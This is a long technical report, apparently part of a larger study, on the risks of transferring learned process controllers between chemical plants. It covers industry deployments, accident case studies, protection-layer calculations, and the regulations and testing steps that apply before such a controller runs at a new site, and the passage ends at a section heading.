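Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several cooperating policies control a unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. In such a unit, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs these gases. Steam then heats the solution to drive the gases off, and pumps return the solution to absorb more.

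Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant, trained the policies on it and checked how they behaved. It then introduced learned control in three phases, adding sections of the unit until the policies controlled the core process. The policies run through the plant's Yokogawa control system, so the existing safety functions still apply.

When several policies are introduced, their order can matter, because a policy that takes over one section becomes part of the plant that the next policy has to control. If engineers later retrain the first policy, the plant changes for the second, even if the equipment stays the same. Introducing the policies in phases also gave the engineers a chance to find such problems while people still ran the rest of the unit.

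Yokogawa reports that the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, ran more steadily and needed far fewer manual interventions. The amine and steam savings may largely be one saving, because a unit that circulates less solution has less to heat. The company doesn't report how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether part of the saving came from running closer to the gas quality limit, which an operator could also choose to do.

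The company called these results initial and said that a detailed evaluation was under way, though its president already said they had "exceeded expectations". More than a year later, neither company seems to have published the evaluation. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* repeats the savings without new measurements. Yokogawa claims that its policies can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent", but the magazine omits this qualification and says that they can adapt to situations outside their training. Neither text specifies the limit, which anyone deciding whether to move a policy to another plant needs to know.

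In November 2025, a panel of engineers from operating and engineering companies chose FKDPP for a Vaaler Award, an industry prize for innovation (Yokogawa, 2025). There is no sign in the announcement that the panel measured anything at Fadhili, so the award can't be treated as independent confirmation of the results there.

#### From projects to a standard product

The butadiene column at Yokkaichi and the acid gas unit at Fadhili have different equipment, measurements and actions, so the policy from Yokkaichi can't have controlled Fadhili. The two projects share the training algorithm, the supplier's experience and probably much of the software. If the company's figures are accurate, results from two such different plants are reasonable evidence that the method can be used widely.

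Yokogawa (2026) has since made AI control a standard feature of CENTUM, its main control system, in a version on sale from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA, the learned policy runs in the same industrial controllers as the PID loops, and operators monitor it on their usual screens. Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975.

The standard feature lets every customer run a policy, but the policy must still be trained with FKDPP. The feature could spread method transfer to many more plants. It might also make policy transfer tempting, because copying a trained policy between two similar columns on the same control system could take far less work than building a second simulator. Nobody has published a test of how well a copied policy would work.

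### Evonik's models at Marl and Antwerp

Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical company Evonik, uses learned models to advise operators at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its COMPAS project covers two processes. One distills a mixture of similar hydrocarbons to separate out 1-butene, a raw material for plastics. The other joins butene molecules into larger ones.

To build the models, Evonik says, its engineers first write a conventional simulation from physical equations and laboratory data and check it against plant records. They then run the simulation for more than a million operating scenarios and train a neural network to reproduce the results. The network takes seconds to find good operating conditions, which can take hours with the simulation. Evonik calls the result a grey-box model because it combines known physics with patterns learned from data.

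This approach avoids one weakness of DeepThermal's simulator. Historical records cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant could reach, but engineers can simulate conditions that never occurred. The network will still reproduce any errors in the physical equations. A million scenarios may also be too few to cover the conditions well. With ten inputs, a regular grid of a million points has only about four values of each input. Well-chosen scenarios and smooth process behaviour reduce this problem, but it grows with every input that another plant adds.

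#### One model or two?

It is unclear whether Marl and Antwerp share a model. Distillation and a chemical reaction follow different equations, so the two processes must need different models. If both sites run the same process, they could share the equations and the training software, but each would probably need a separate check against its own records, because two distillation columns can differ in their number of trays, heat losses and feed.

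*Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026) notes that most fast models of distillation columns work only for fixed chemicals and a narrow range of operating conditions. The paper proposes a single model for wider use. Such a model could make it easier to move a controller between sites, but it predicts how a column behaves and doesn't decide how to run it. The owner of the target plant would still have to supply its energy prices, product limits and controls.

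Evonik's work shows that a company may also choose a different approach for each site. In April 2026, Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot at a plant in Singapore, with models built from that plant's data. Imubit, an American supplier, develops the models with Evonik's engineers to study how the plant's catalyst ages and how to balance throughput, yield, stability and energy costs. The announcement doesn't mention reusing the European models.

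#### Six per cent less steam

The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use in the 1-butene distillation fell by an average of 6% after operators received the COMPAS dashboard in late 2024. Product quality stayed within its limits. The figure comes from a paper that Evonik's researchers published in a journal in October 2026. Other engineers can therefore examine the method, which they can't do for the results from Fadhili.

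Evonik also gives a figure of about 6%, but for specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. If a column's daily steam use falls by 6%, from 100 tonnes to 94, while its output falls from 50 tonnes to 47, its specific consumption is still 2. A saving in specific consumption is therefore better evidence than a fall in daily steam use, though a change in the feed could affect both.

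Evonik estimates that savings could eventually reach 9 to 18%, but this forecast is not evidence of what the present models have achieved.

### Advice to operators and direct control

DeepThermal, COMPAS and the Singapore pilot leave the final decision to people. This is a sensible way to start at a new plant, because operators can reject advice that doesn't suit their equipment. However, it means the results reflect the combined performance of the policy and its operators, who may have prevented the policy's worst mistakes.

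Suppose one recommendation in 200 is harmful and operators catch nine in ten of these. Then only one recommendation in 2,000 causes harm. If the owner later connects the policy directly to the valves, harmful actions become ten times as frequent, although neither the policy nor the plant has changed.

An engineer also learns little about stability while the controller only advises an operator. The heated tank with twice the gain and twice the dead time had a gain margin of 0.79, so its temperature swings grew. If a cautious operator promptly moves the valve only half as far as the controller recommends, the margin doubles to 1.57 and the swings die out. The plant would seem fine while the operator moved the valve, but become unstable once the controller moved it directly.

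Operators may also be too slow to test a fast policy. DeepThermal was trained on records with a reading every 20 to 30 seconds. If the policy updated its advice as often, an operator with 30 settings would receive at least 86,400 recommended values a day. People can follow only the slow changes in such advice, so months of successful use may leave the fast ones untested.

The screen's design can weaken the protection that operators provide. DeepThermal marks a setting in red when it is far from the recommended value and in yellow when the difference is moderate. The colours show disagreement with the policy, whether or not the policy is right. After a poor transfer, the policy's recommendations would probably differ from the operators' settings more often, so more settings would appear in red. New operators in particular might then think they were running the plant badly.

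Evonik is developing a way to send its models' results to the control system automatically, according to Chemical Processing. Once it does, the record from the advisory period would be most useful if it included which advice operators rejected and why. For example, operators might have rejected a recommendation because a valve sticks at one site, which could be a limit that nobody had written down.

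### What these reports leave out

All of these reports describe successes. By contrast, the Darmstadt factory's researchers published a test in which the learned policy cost more to run than the old rules. Suppliers have little reason to publish such results, and plant owners may not want competitors, insurers or regulators to read about them. The number of learned controllers that owners have tried and switched off is therefore unknown.

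Even if every installation were reported, four successes would be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If half of all installations failed, four randomly chosen ones would all succeed about 6% of the time. With four successes, the usual 95% upper confidence limit for the failure rate is 53%. That limit is valid only if the installations are independent and all of them are reported. If companies choose which ones to announce, the true rate could be even higher.

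The companies behind these reports have different interests. Yokogawa sells the control system it describes, and DeepThermal's developers worked for the company behind the product. Evonik developed COMPAS for its own plants and pays for the steam, so it loses money if it wrongly believes that COMPAS saves steam. But Evonik also benefits from a reputation for efficiency, and its engineers chose the project and measured the result.

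Most of the figures compare a period before the change of controller with a period after it. Other changes in between, such as cleaning a heat exchanger, receiving a purer feed or losing a large customer, can reduce energy use. Owners may also buy a new controller after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably look better even without it. The cooling trial avoided many of these problems by alternating the two controllers every day. A distillation column may need hours to settle after a switch, but its owner could alternate weekly and leave out the first day of each week.

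Evonik and Imubit plan to agree on baselines and methods of measurement during their pilot, and Evonik will decide on any deployment after reviewing the results. Settling the baselines and methods before the results are known makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison. The companies announced the pilot at the start, so outsiders can notice if they report no results.

A report of an average saving should also state how long the controller was running. A policy that saves 12% when it runs saves about 6% over the year if operators switch it off half the time. They are also likely to switch it off when conditions are difficult, such as during start-ups, equipment faults and unusual feeds. Yokogawa does not report how long the controller ran at Fadhili, or how many times operators or safety systems had to step in.

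## What accident records show about controls that do not fit the plant

Suppliers rarely publish their failures, but public bodies often investigate serious accidents and publish what went wrong. If a learned controller had caused serious harm after a move between plants, accident records would be a likely place to find the case.

### The search for a case

Keyword searches of the web in October 2026 found no such case. The searches were for official accident investigations and for entries in two collections of reports of harm involving AI, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. They did not cover every entry, so they could have missed a case described in unusual terms.

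The closest industrial matches were mostly accidents with robots. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 69* records the death of a worker at a car parts factory in India who reached behind a machine to free a piece of metal, and *Incident 620* records an injury to an engineer at a Tesla factory in Texas. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) describes a laboratory test of a cyberattack on industrial controllers. A process safety blog's *AI accident* (2024) describes a learned system that decides when a chemical plant can safely open its exhaust vents, but the scenario is hypothetical.

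The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor would probably miss most plant upsets. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and relies on reports by third parties. The OECD's monitor draws on mainstream media, as the OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) explains, and a reactor that overheats and shuts down safely is unlikely to make the news. RISI, a database of incidents with industrial control systems, would be a better place to look, but its last update was in January 2015. One of its entries shows that giving a plant the wrong control program is a mistake much older than learned control. The entry comes from a British food and drink plant in 1997 and is titled "Wrong Code Downloaded to PLC Causes Plant to Shutdown", where PLC stands for programmable logic controller.

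The lack of cases is also weak evidence because few plants use learned controllers. If 100 plants had each run one for three years without an accident, the usual 95% upper limit on the accident rate would be 3/300, or one accident per 100 plant-years. Confirming a rate below one per 10,000 plant-years would take about 30,000 accident-free plant-years. There is almost no published experience with policies moved unchanged from one process plant to another.

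Conventional control systems have a much longer record. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* (2015) examines 325 accidents up to the end of 2012. In 275 of them, a fault in the control electronics, programs or screens, or a mistake by the people supervising them, caused the accident or made it worse. In the other 50, the problem was too little automation. More than half of the accidents involving these systems happened outside normal operation, for example during maintenance or a restart. Chemical plants had the most accidents. The ministry notes that many of these plants make a range of products, which leads to situations that nobody anticipated when the automation was introduced. Failure rates can't be calculated from the collection because it doesn't record hours of operation.

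### Ariane 5: software that met a new trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after its main engine ignited, and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the measuring platform before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

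The alignment function calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions, but they protected only four, to limit the computer's workload. They left the horizontal value unprotected because they believed it would stay well within range, and on Ariane 4 it did. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the value became too large to convert.

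The computer then shut down, as its specification required for any such error. Because the backup had identical hardware and software, it had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main flight computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Using a second copy of a transferred policy as a backup would have the same problem, because both copies would choose the same wrong action.

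Engineers had tested the inertial unit rigorously, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Later tests of the whole flight control system simulated the trajectory, but used a software model in place of the real unit. The project had originally planned to include the real unit, but dropped this plan in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, a simulation that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

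The Board wrote that every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its operating restrictions. For a learned policy, that statement would describe its operating envelope.

A neural network would be harder to check than the Ariane software. The Ariane fault was in one line of code, and an engineer could have found it by comparing that line with the new trajectory. A network's assumptions are spread over thousands of numbers, and nobody wrote them down. A network also keeps producing plausible actions outside its training range, while the Ariane computer stopped when a value went out of range. Plant owners do have one advantage, which is that most plants can shut down safely, unlike a rocket in flight.

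### T2 Laboratories: a recipe that outgrew its cooling

T2 Laboratories was a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, that made a petrol additive. On 19 December 2007, its reactor exploded with the force of about 635 kg of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated. Its report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the reaction ran out of control because the reactor had too little cooling.

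T2 had carried over its recipe from the laboratory. One of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor, which sometimes needed heating but never cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. A reaction's heat output grows with its volume, but a vessel loses heat through its surface. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has only about 440 times the surface, so each litre has about 1/21 of the wall area through which to lose heat.

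The production reactor had a water-cooled jacket, and T2 added cooling to the first step of the process after the first full-size batch heated up unexpectedly. The fifth batch ran out of control, and the tenth also became hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe after each batch instead of repeating a recipe to isolate the problem, and declared the start-up a success after the eleventh. At batch 42, it increased the batch size by a third. The CSB found no record of any analysis of how this would affect the cooling or the pressure relief.

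Another mistaken assumption was that the chemistry would stay the same at higher temperatures. The chemist's tests never went above 193 °C. When the CSB tested the recipe, it found that above about 199 °C the sodium in the mixture also reacted with the solvent, and the temperature rose at 1,300 °C per minute. T2's procedure started the cooling at 182 °C, only about 17 °C below where this second reaction began.

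The cooling water came from the city supply through a single control valve, and the operator had no backup immediately available. The CSB didn't determine which part of the cooling system failed. At 1:23 pm, the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and the reactor burst at 1:33.

The laboratory tests did not reveal the danger because they stayed below the temperature at which the second reaction starts and used a vessel that lost heat easily. A consultant had advised T2 to carry out a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of what could happen if conditions or equipment did not behave as planned. The CSB found no evidence that T2 did one, and the U.S. process safety rules that require a hazard analysis did not cover this step.

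T2 had also made 174 batches without an explosion. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only an explosion risk above 1.7% per batch. At T2's rate of three batches a week, a risk of 1.7% would mean two or three explosions a year, so the 174 successful batches were little evidence of safety.

The T2 accident is relevant to learned control because the plant ran for years with too little cooling in reserve. T2 had not moved a controller, and the CSB found no evidence that the control system malfunctioned. The root cause was that T2 did not recognise the hazard, and no controller can cool a reactor if the cooling water doesn't arrive. A policy might learn to run a reactor hot at a plant where the jacket can always bring the temperature back down. At a plant with less cooling per litre, the same policy might also work for years, then lose control of the temperature when a valve stuck or the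 water pressure fell.

Cooling failures still threaten people outside the plant. In May 2026, a tank containing 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a chemical used to make plastics, overheated at an aerospace firm in Orange County, California, forcing 50,000 people from their homes. The authorities suspected a failed cooling system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Industry was warned for years about chemical 'runaway' dangers* (2026).

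### From a poor fit to a release

In most plants, several protections have to fail before a badly fitting controller hurts anyone. Suppose a transferred policy holds a reactor at 80 °C. An alarm sounds at 90 °C, and at 100 °C an automatic shutdown stops the feed and turns the cooling up to maximum. Above 110 °C, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

The policy might make the reactor's temperature swing more and more widely. On the heated tank with twice the process gain and twice the dead time, each swing was nearly twice as large as the one before and took about seven and a half minutes. If the reactor behaved the same way, a swing of 1 °C would grow to the alarm limit after about 27 minutes and to the shutdown limit about 8 minutes later. An operator would have those 8 minutes to notice the alarm, realise that the controller was causing the swings and switch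 to manual control. A real reactor could leave even less time, because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter.

A wrong setpoint gives less warning. If the policy holds this reactor steadily at 88 °C because that worked well at the source plant, no alarm sounds. But if a richer feed or a dirty heat exchanger then raises the temperature by 15 °C, the reactor will reach 103 °C and trigger the shutdown. From the correct setpoint of 80 °C, the same rise would take it only to 95 °C, which is high enough to sound the alarm but not to trigger the shutdown.

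A policy that controls several loops can disturb all of them, so operators may also have to deal with many alarms at once, and the first alarm may not point to the cause. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, suggest that AI could help operators diagnose a plant's condition during such alarm floods. They also warn that operators can come to rely too heavily on AI, and that people who no longer carry out the main control tasks may be less able to intervene.

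The owner loses some production when the automatic shutdown works, but if it fails, the pressure can rise until a relief valve or a rupture disc, a thin plate designed to burst, releases the contents. Even a controlled release can be toxic or flammable. If the relief device is too small or opens too late, the vessel itself may burst.

### Damage without an alarm

Some damage builds up while every reading stays within its limits. Corrosion thins the walls of vessels and pipes, and repeated changes in pressure or temperature cause fatigue cracks that slowly grow.

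A common rule for fatigue in welded steel is that halving the size of the stress cycles allows eight times as many before failure. Suppose a vessel normally heats up and cools down once a day, and a poorly fitting policy adds stress swings half as large every seven and a half minutes. The 192 extra swings a day do as much damage as 24 full cycles, so a vessel designed to last 30 years might last little more than one. Very small swings may do almost no damage, in which case the rule would overstate their effect.

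Corrosion often speeds up with temperature too. If its rate doubles with every 10 °C, like the reaction rates in the earlier rule of thumb, raising a setpoint by 10 °C halves the life of a pipe wall. If the reward includes only energy use and yield, training does not penalize the policy for this damage. The higher temperature may have done no harm at the source plant if its pipes were a more resistant steel.

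Inspections can find this kind of damage, but the owner has to act on the results. Chemical Processing's *CSB Finds Engineering, HMI Issues in Shell Furnace Explosion* includes a recent example from a paper mill in Longview, Washington, where an inspection found significant thinning in the wall of a storage tank. Months later, in May 2026, the tank failed and released about 900,000 gallons of hot, caustic liquid, killing 11 workers. The CSB's investigation is still open, and the article mentions no learned controller. An owner who moves a learned controller may need to inspect more often at first, because the old inspection schedule was based on the old rate of wear.

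### How a poor fit changes the accident rate

Safety engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how well several protections work together. For a plant with an alarm and an automatic shutdown, the calculation is

accidents per year = excursions per year × chance that the alarm response fails × chance that the shutdown fails.

Here, an excursion is a departure from normal limits that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

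| Situation | Excursions per year | Alarm response fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller fits the plant | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 |
| Poor fit, operators have time to respond | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Poor fit, operators have no time to respond | 1 | Always | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

The first row gives one accident in 10,000 years, and the last gives one in 100. The shutdown system is the same in both. The poor fit makes excursions ten times as frequent, and the loss of the operators' response multiplies the accident rate by ten again.

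For an ordinary control system, HSE does not allow an owner to claim a failure rate below about 0.09 a year, and the excursion rate in the first row is close to that limit. An owner would need evidence from the target plant to assume that a transferred policy performs that well.

More frequent shutdowns also bring risks. The plant needs its automatic shutdown about once in 100 years in the first row and about once a year in the last. Every shutdown is followed by a restart, and more than half of the French accidents happened in phases outside normal operation, which include restarts.

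The multiplication works only while excursions are rare. Suppose the shutdown system develops a hidden fault at a rate of 0.02 a year and engineers test it once a year. It is then out of action about 1% of the time on average, which gives the 1 in 100 in the table. If the policy caused an excursion every week and operators couldn't respond, the formula would give 0.52 accidents a year. The true rate can't exceed 0.02, because the shutdown has to fail before each accident. But almost every hidden fault would lead to an accident within about a week, before engineers could find it in the yearly test.

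The calculation can also leave out accidents in which no component breaks. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that computer control and more complex plants have made other causes more important, and that the process industry needs analysis tools that cover them. In the Ariane 5 accident, for example, both inertial units were working until their software shut them down.

### When the safety system doesn't fit either

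The controller's quality matters even when the plant has a good safety system. In the table, the shutdown system prevents 99% of the accidents that would otherwise happen, whichever controller is running. A controller that fits the plant reduces the accident rate by another factor of 100 compared with the worst case. The safety system achieves its reduction only if it is independent of the controller and set for the target plant.

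Like HSE, Ringstad and colleagues call for independent safety barriers. A 1997 accident at a French ammonia plant, described by the French Ministry of Ecology, shows what can happen without them. The plant's safety system depended on its process control system. A false signal that a compressor had stopped caused a valve to close, and a vessel filled with liquid ammonia. The local control system gave no alarm. Ammonia escaped and poisoned workers nearby, and the control room operator raised the alarm after smelling the ammonia. The owner later installed a safety mechanism that did not depend on the process controller.

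A shared sensor can also make every layer fail at once. Suppose that the controller, the alarm and the shutdown all use the same thermometer, and that one excursion in 20 happens because the thermometer reads too low. The controller then adds heat, and the alarm and the shutdown don't respond. Even at the first row's 0.1 excursions a year, this causes 0.005 accidents a year, 50 times the rate in the table.

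An independent system can still have the wrong settings. T2's rupture disc was sized for the hydrogen produced in normal operation and set to burst at 400 psi (about 28 bar). The CSB found that once the second reaction had started, a relief device with that setting probably would not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disc set to burst at 75 psi (about 5 bar) would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second.

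An owner can make the same mistake by copying safety settings along with a policy. In the earlier example, the shutdown acts at 100 °C and the reaction outruns the cooling at 110 °C. If weaker cooling at the target plant lowers that point to 97 °C, a shutdown at 100 °C will work as designed but act too late. The chance that it fails to stop such an excursion rises from 1 in 100 to nearly 1. A target plant that is already running will normally have its own settings, so this mistake is more likely at a newly built copy of the source plant.

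Protection may also cover only some operating conditions. Before an explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, in June 2025, the company had identified the backflow of flammable gas into a furnace as a potentially fatal hazard. According to Chemical Processing, automatic protection was available, but Shell had not configured it for when double isolation separated the furnace from the process. It relied on 11 administrative controls instead. Someone then mistakenly opened two valves from a screen that showed three nearly identical ones. The explosion caused about $95 million in damage but no deaths or serious injuries. People made this mistake, but a learned policy could also put a plant into a condition that its protection doesn't cover, particularly if the source plant never operated that way.

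A more reliable safety system could in principle compensate for a poor controller. To bring the accident rate in the last row of the table back to 0.0001 a year, the shutdown could fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, instead of once in 100. Most process plants aim for far less reliability than that, and improving the controller's fit would usually be easier.

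## What has to be verified before the controller runs at the new plant

Laws and standards already require some checks before a plant changes its controller, but most were written for conventional controls. An owner who wants to install a trained policy from another plant must find out which rules apply, and then test much that those rules don't cover.

### Management of change in the United States

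The main US rule on hazardous chemical processes is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, the government's online text, current as of 13 August 2026). It covers processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. It does not cover most building heating and cooling systems.

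The rule requires management of change, a written procedure for reviewing changes before anyone makes them. The review must cover the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Operators must be trained before the changed process starts. In an appendix, "computer program revisions" count as equipment changes. Replacing a plant's controller with a policy from another site should therefore trigger a review, although neither the management-of-change clause nor the appendix's passage on changes mentions AI.

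The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. If the specification requires only that the controller hold a reactor at 80 ± 2 °C, an owner could claim that a learned policy satisfies it. The claim would be weak, because a policy can hold that temperature in normal operation and still have a poor stability margin.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to retraining. The networks in the trial at two cooling plants retrained every day. If each retraining counted as a program revision, the owner would need 365 reviews a year, but if none did, the policy could change without limit after its first approval. An owner could approve a range of updates in advance, together with the tests each must pass, but the rule doesn't describe this.

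A new plant must have a separate pre-startup safety review and complete a hazard analysis before it starts up. An existing plant needs the review only if the change alters its written safety information, such as the safe temperature limits or the piping diagrams, and a new policy may alter none of it. The same policy could therefore be checked more strictly at a newly built sister plant than at an old plant with less familiar equipment.

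### Standards for safety systems and for AI

IEC 61511 is the international standard for specifying, designing, installing, operating and maintaining safety instrumented systems in the process industry (IEC, 2016). The set of documents that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. HSE recognises the standard as good practice when it assesses whether a British plant complies with the law (*Functional Safety Implementation on an Ageing Plant*, 2016).

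Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018) reports that changes to a safety instrumented system must meet the standard. But a learned policy normally belongs to the ordinary control system, so installing one may not change the safety system. According to the consultancy Kenexis, the standard also requires a hazard and risk assessment that gives the likelihood of each hazardous event and considers start-up, shutdown and upsets. That likelihood depends partly on how often the controller lets the process leave its limits, so the owner should check the old estimate. It is less clear that a change of controller alone requires a new assessment.

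A newly built plant needs its own functional safety assessment, a formal review carried out in stages. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) gives guidance on the first three stages.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals specifically with AI, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. The British catalogue still lists ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) as current, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text. The report classifies AI by its role. Levels A and B cover AI used inside a safety function or to develop one. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, and Level D covers AI separated well enough to have no effect on it.

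The report's example of Level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a badly fitting process controller does. At Level C, the report's example table provides only for learning that finishes before operation, with learning during operation reserved for Level D. Fine-tuning a policy on the running target plant would therefore fall outside the scheme in most cases. Moving a policy doesn't change its level, because the level depends on what the AI does, not on where it was trained.

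A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. The first part will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a project that began in February 2025. BSI's *Artificial intelligence* describes a second part with guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples, and the comment period for a draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. The scope of the first part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, which is the usual arrangement for a learned plant controller, but it doesn't mention moves between sites.

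### The security agencies' guidance and the EU AI Act

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends testing away from the live plant first, setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, and adding the AI's possible failures to existing safety procedures. It warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate, but it has no separate advice on moving a model to another site. It also notes that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

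The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This list does not include chemical production, although the Act has separate provisions for AI in regulated products such as machinery. It is unclear whether a policy that runs a power station's boiler is a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people or property, but its preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors.

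If the Act does apply, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. Moving a policy to a plant within its declared purpose would probably not count as such a modification. The Act also requires training data to take account of the setting in which the system is meant to work, so an owner has grounds to ask the supplier what the data contain about plants like the target. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

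### Comparing the plants and defining the envelope

Complying with these texts would not show that a policy suits the target plant. The tests that could show this are best done in order, because each one makes the next safer.

Engineers can begin with step tests at several operating points to measure the new plant's process gain, dead time and time constant. They also need to compare units, sensor positions, feeds, equipment limits and the times at which each controller acts between the two plants. They can then use the source plant's training records to check which conditions the policy's training covered.

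Readings have to be compared in combination as well as one at a time. Suppose feed flow ranges from 50 to 100 tonnes a day at both plants and cooling water from 10 to 25 °C. At the source, flow was high only in winter, when the water was cold. At the target, it is high in summer. Both readings stay within their old ranges, but the combination of high flow and warm water is new to the policy. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to find such gaps, particularly when there are many inputs. Comparing readings also misses anything that neither plant measures, such as the age of a catalyst.

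The next step is to define the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which tests have shown that the controller works. This differs from the plant's safe limits, because a reactor may be safe up to 100 °C even if nobody has tested the controller above 85 °C. The envelope also needs to include which machines are running, how fast conditions may change and which sensors must work. The source plant's envelope is a useful first draft, but only tests for the target plant can confirm it.

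TR 5469 ties test data to the hazard analysis. For each hazard, engineers check that the data contain enough examples, and that these are varied enough and cover the different ways the hazard can arise. For a loss of cooling, the data would have to include a stuck valve, a slowly fouling jacket and warm supply water, each at high and low feed rates. Engineers also check that the policy's results stay stable when the inputs vary slightly. These checks can miss hazards that nobody has identified. The owners of T2 Laboratories didn't know about the second reaction, so it would not have been on a list of hazards.

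### Testing on a simulator of the target

A simulator fitted to the target plant lets engineers try dangerous conditions without risk. They should change several parameters in the same run. Suppose the heated tank's gain and dead time could each be one to two times their values at the source plant. Changing only one never makes the loop unstable, but if both vary independently and uniformly over that range, about 10% of the combinations are unstable. Thirty random combinations would have a 96% chance of including at least one unstable combination.

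Random tests are poor at finding rare failures. If one parameter combination in 1,000 fails, 30 runs have a 3% chance of finding a failure, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Engineers can also test the extreme combinations, but ten parameters with a high and a low value each already make 1,024. Testing extremes also misses failures in the middle of a range, such as one at the coolant temperature where a reactor's process gain changes sign.

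The simulator needs its own tests. Engineers can fit it to one set of records from the new plant and check its predictions against another, preferably one in which operators changed the controls on purpose. The sensitivity tests from the cooling trial would show whether the simulator responds correctly to each action. CISA recommends moving from simple simulations to more realistic ones that include real control hardware. Connecting the plant's control computer to the simulated process can reveal communication delays that a software-only test misses.

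Even a well-fitted simulator can miss effects that its designers left out or that could not be seen in the new plant's records, as may have happened at Darmstadt.

### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live readings from the target plant and computes actions, but the old controller still runs the plant. Engineers record both sets of actions and investigate the differences. Shadow mode quickly exposes temperatures in the wrong unit, missing readings, slow computation and requests for impossible valve positions. Operators can point out actions that would break unwritten limits. The team can also compare the simulator's predictions with what the plant did under the old controller.

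Shadow mode does not show how the plant responds to the policy's own actions. In the heated tank with twice the gain and twice the dead time, the existing controller holds the temperature within 0.2 °C, so the transferred PI controller, with its gain of 5, computes immediate valve movements of about one percentage point. These look harmless, and would still look harmless after a year in shadow mode, because the temperature would begin to swing only when the transferred controller moved the valve and had to react to the results.

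A controller with a memory can also give misleading results in shadow mode. Suppose the transferred PI controller uses a thermometer that reads 0.1 °C lower than the old controller's. It computes a steady error that it cannot correct, so its integral term increases the requested valve opening by 0.05 points every minute, or 72 points in a day. If someone handed over control without resetting the integral term, the valve would open wide at once. A meta-learned tuner has a similar problem because it estimates the process from the effects of its settings, and its settings have no effect in shadow mode.

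How often the learned controller agrees with the old one is a poor measure of success, because a controller that always agreed would save nothing. If they differ 5% of the time, the expected savings and the new risks both come from that 5%, and the records don't show what would have happened if the learned controller had been running then.

### Handing over control in stages

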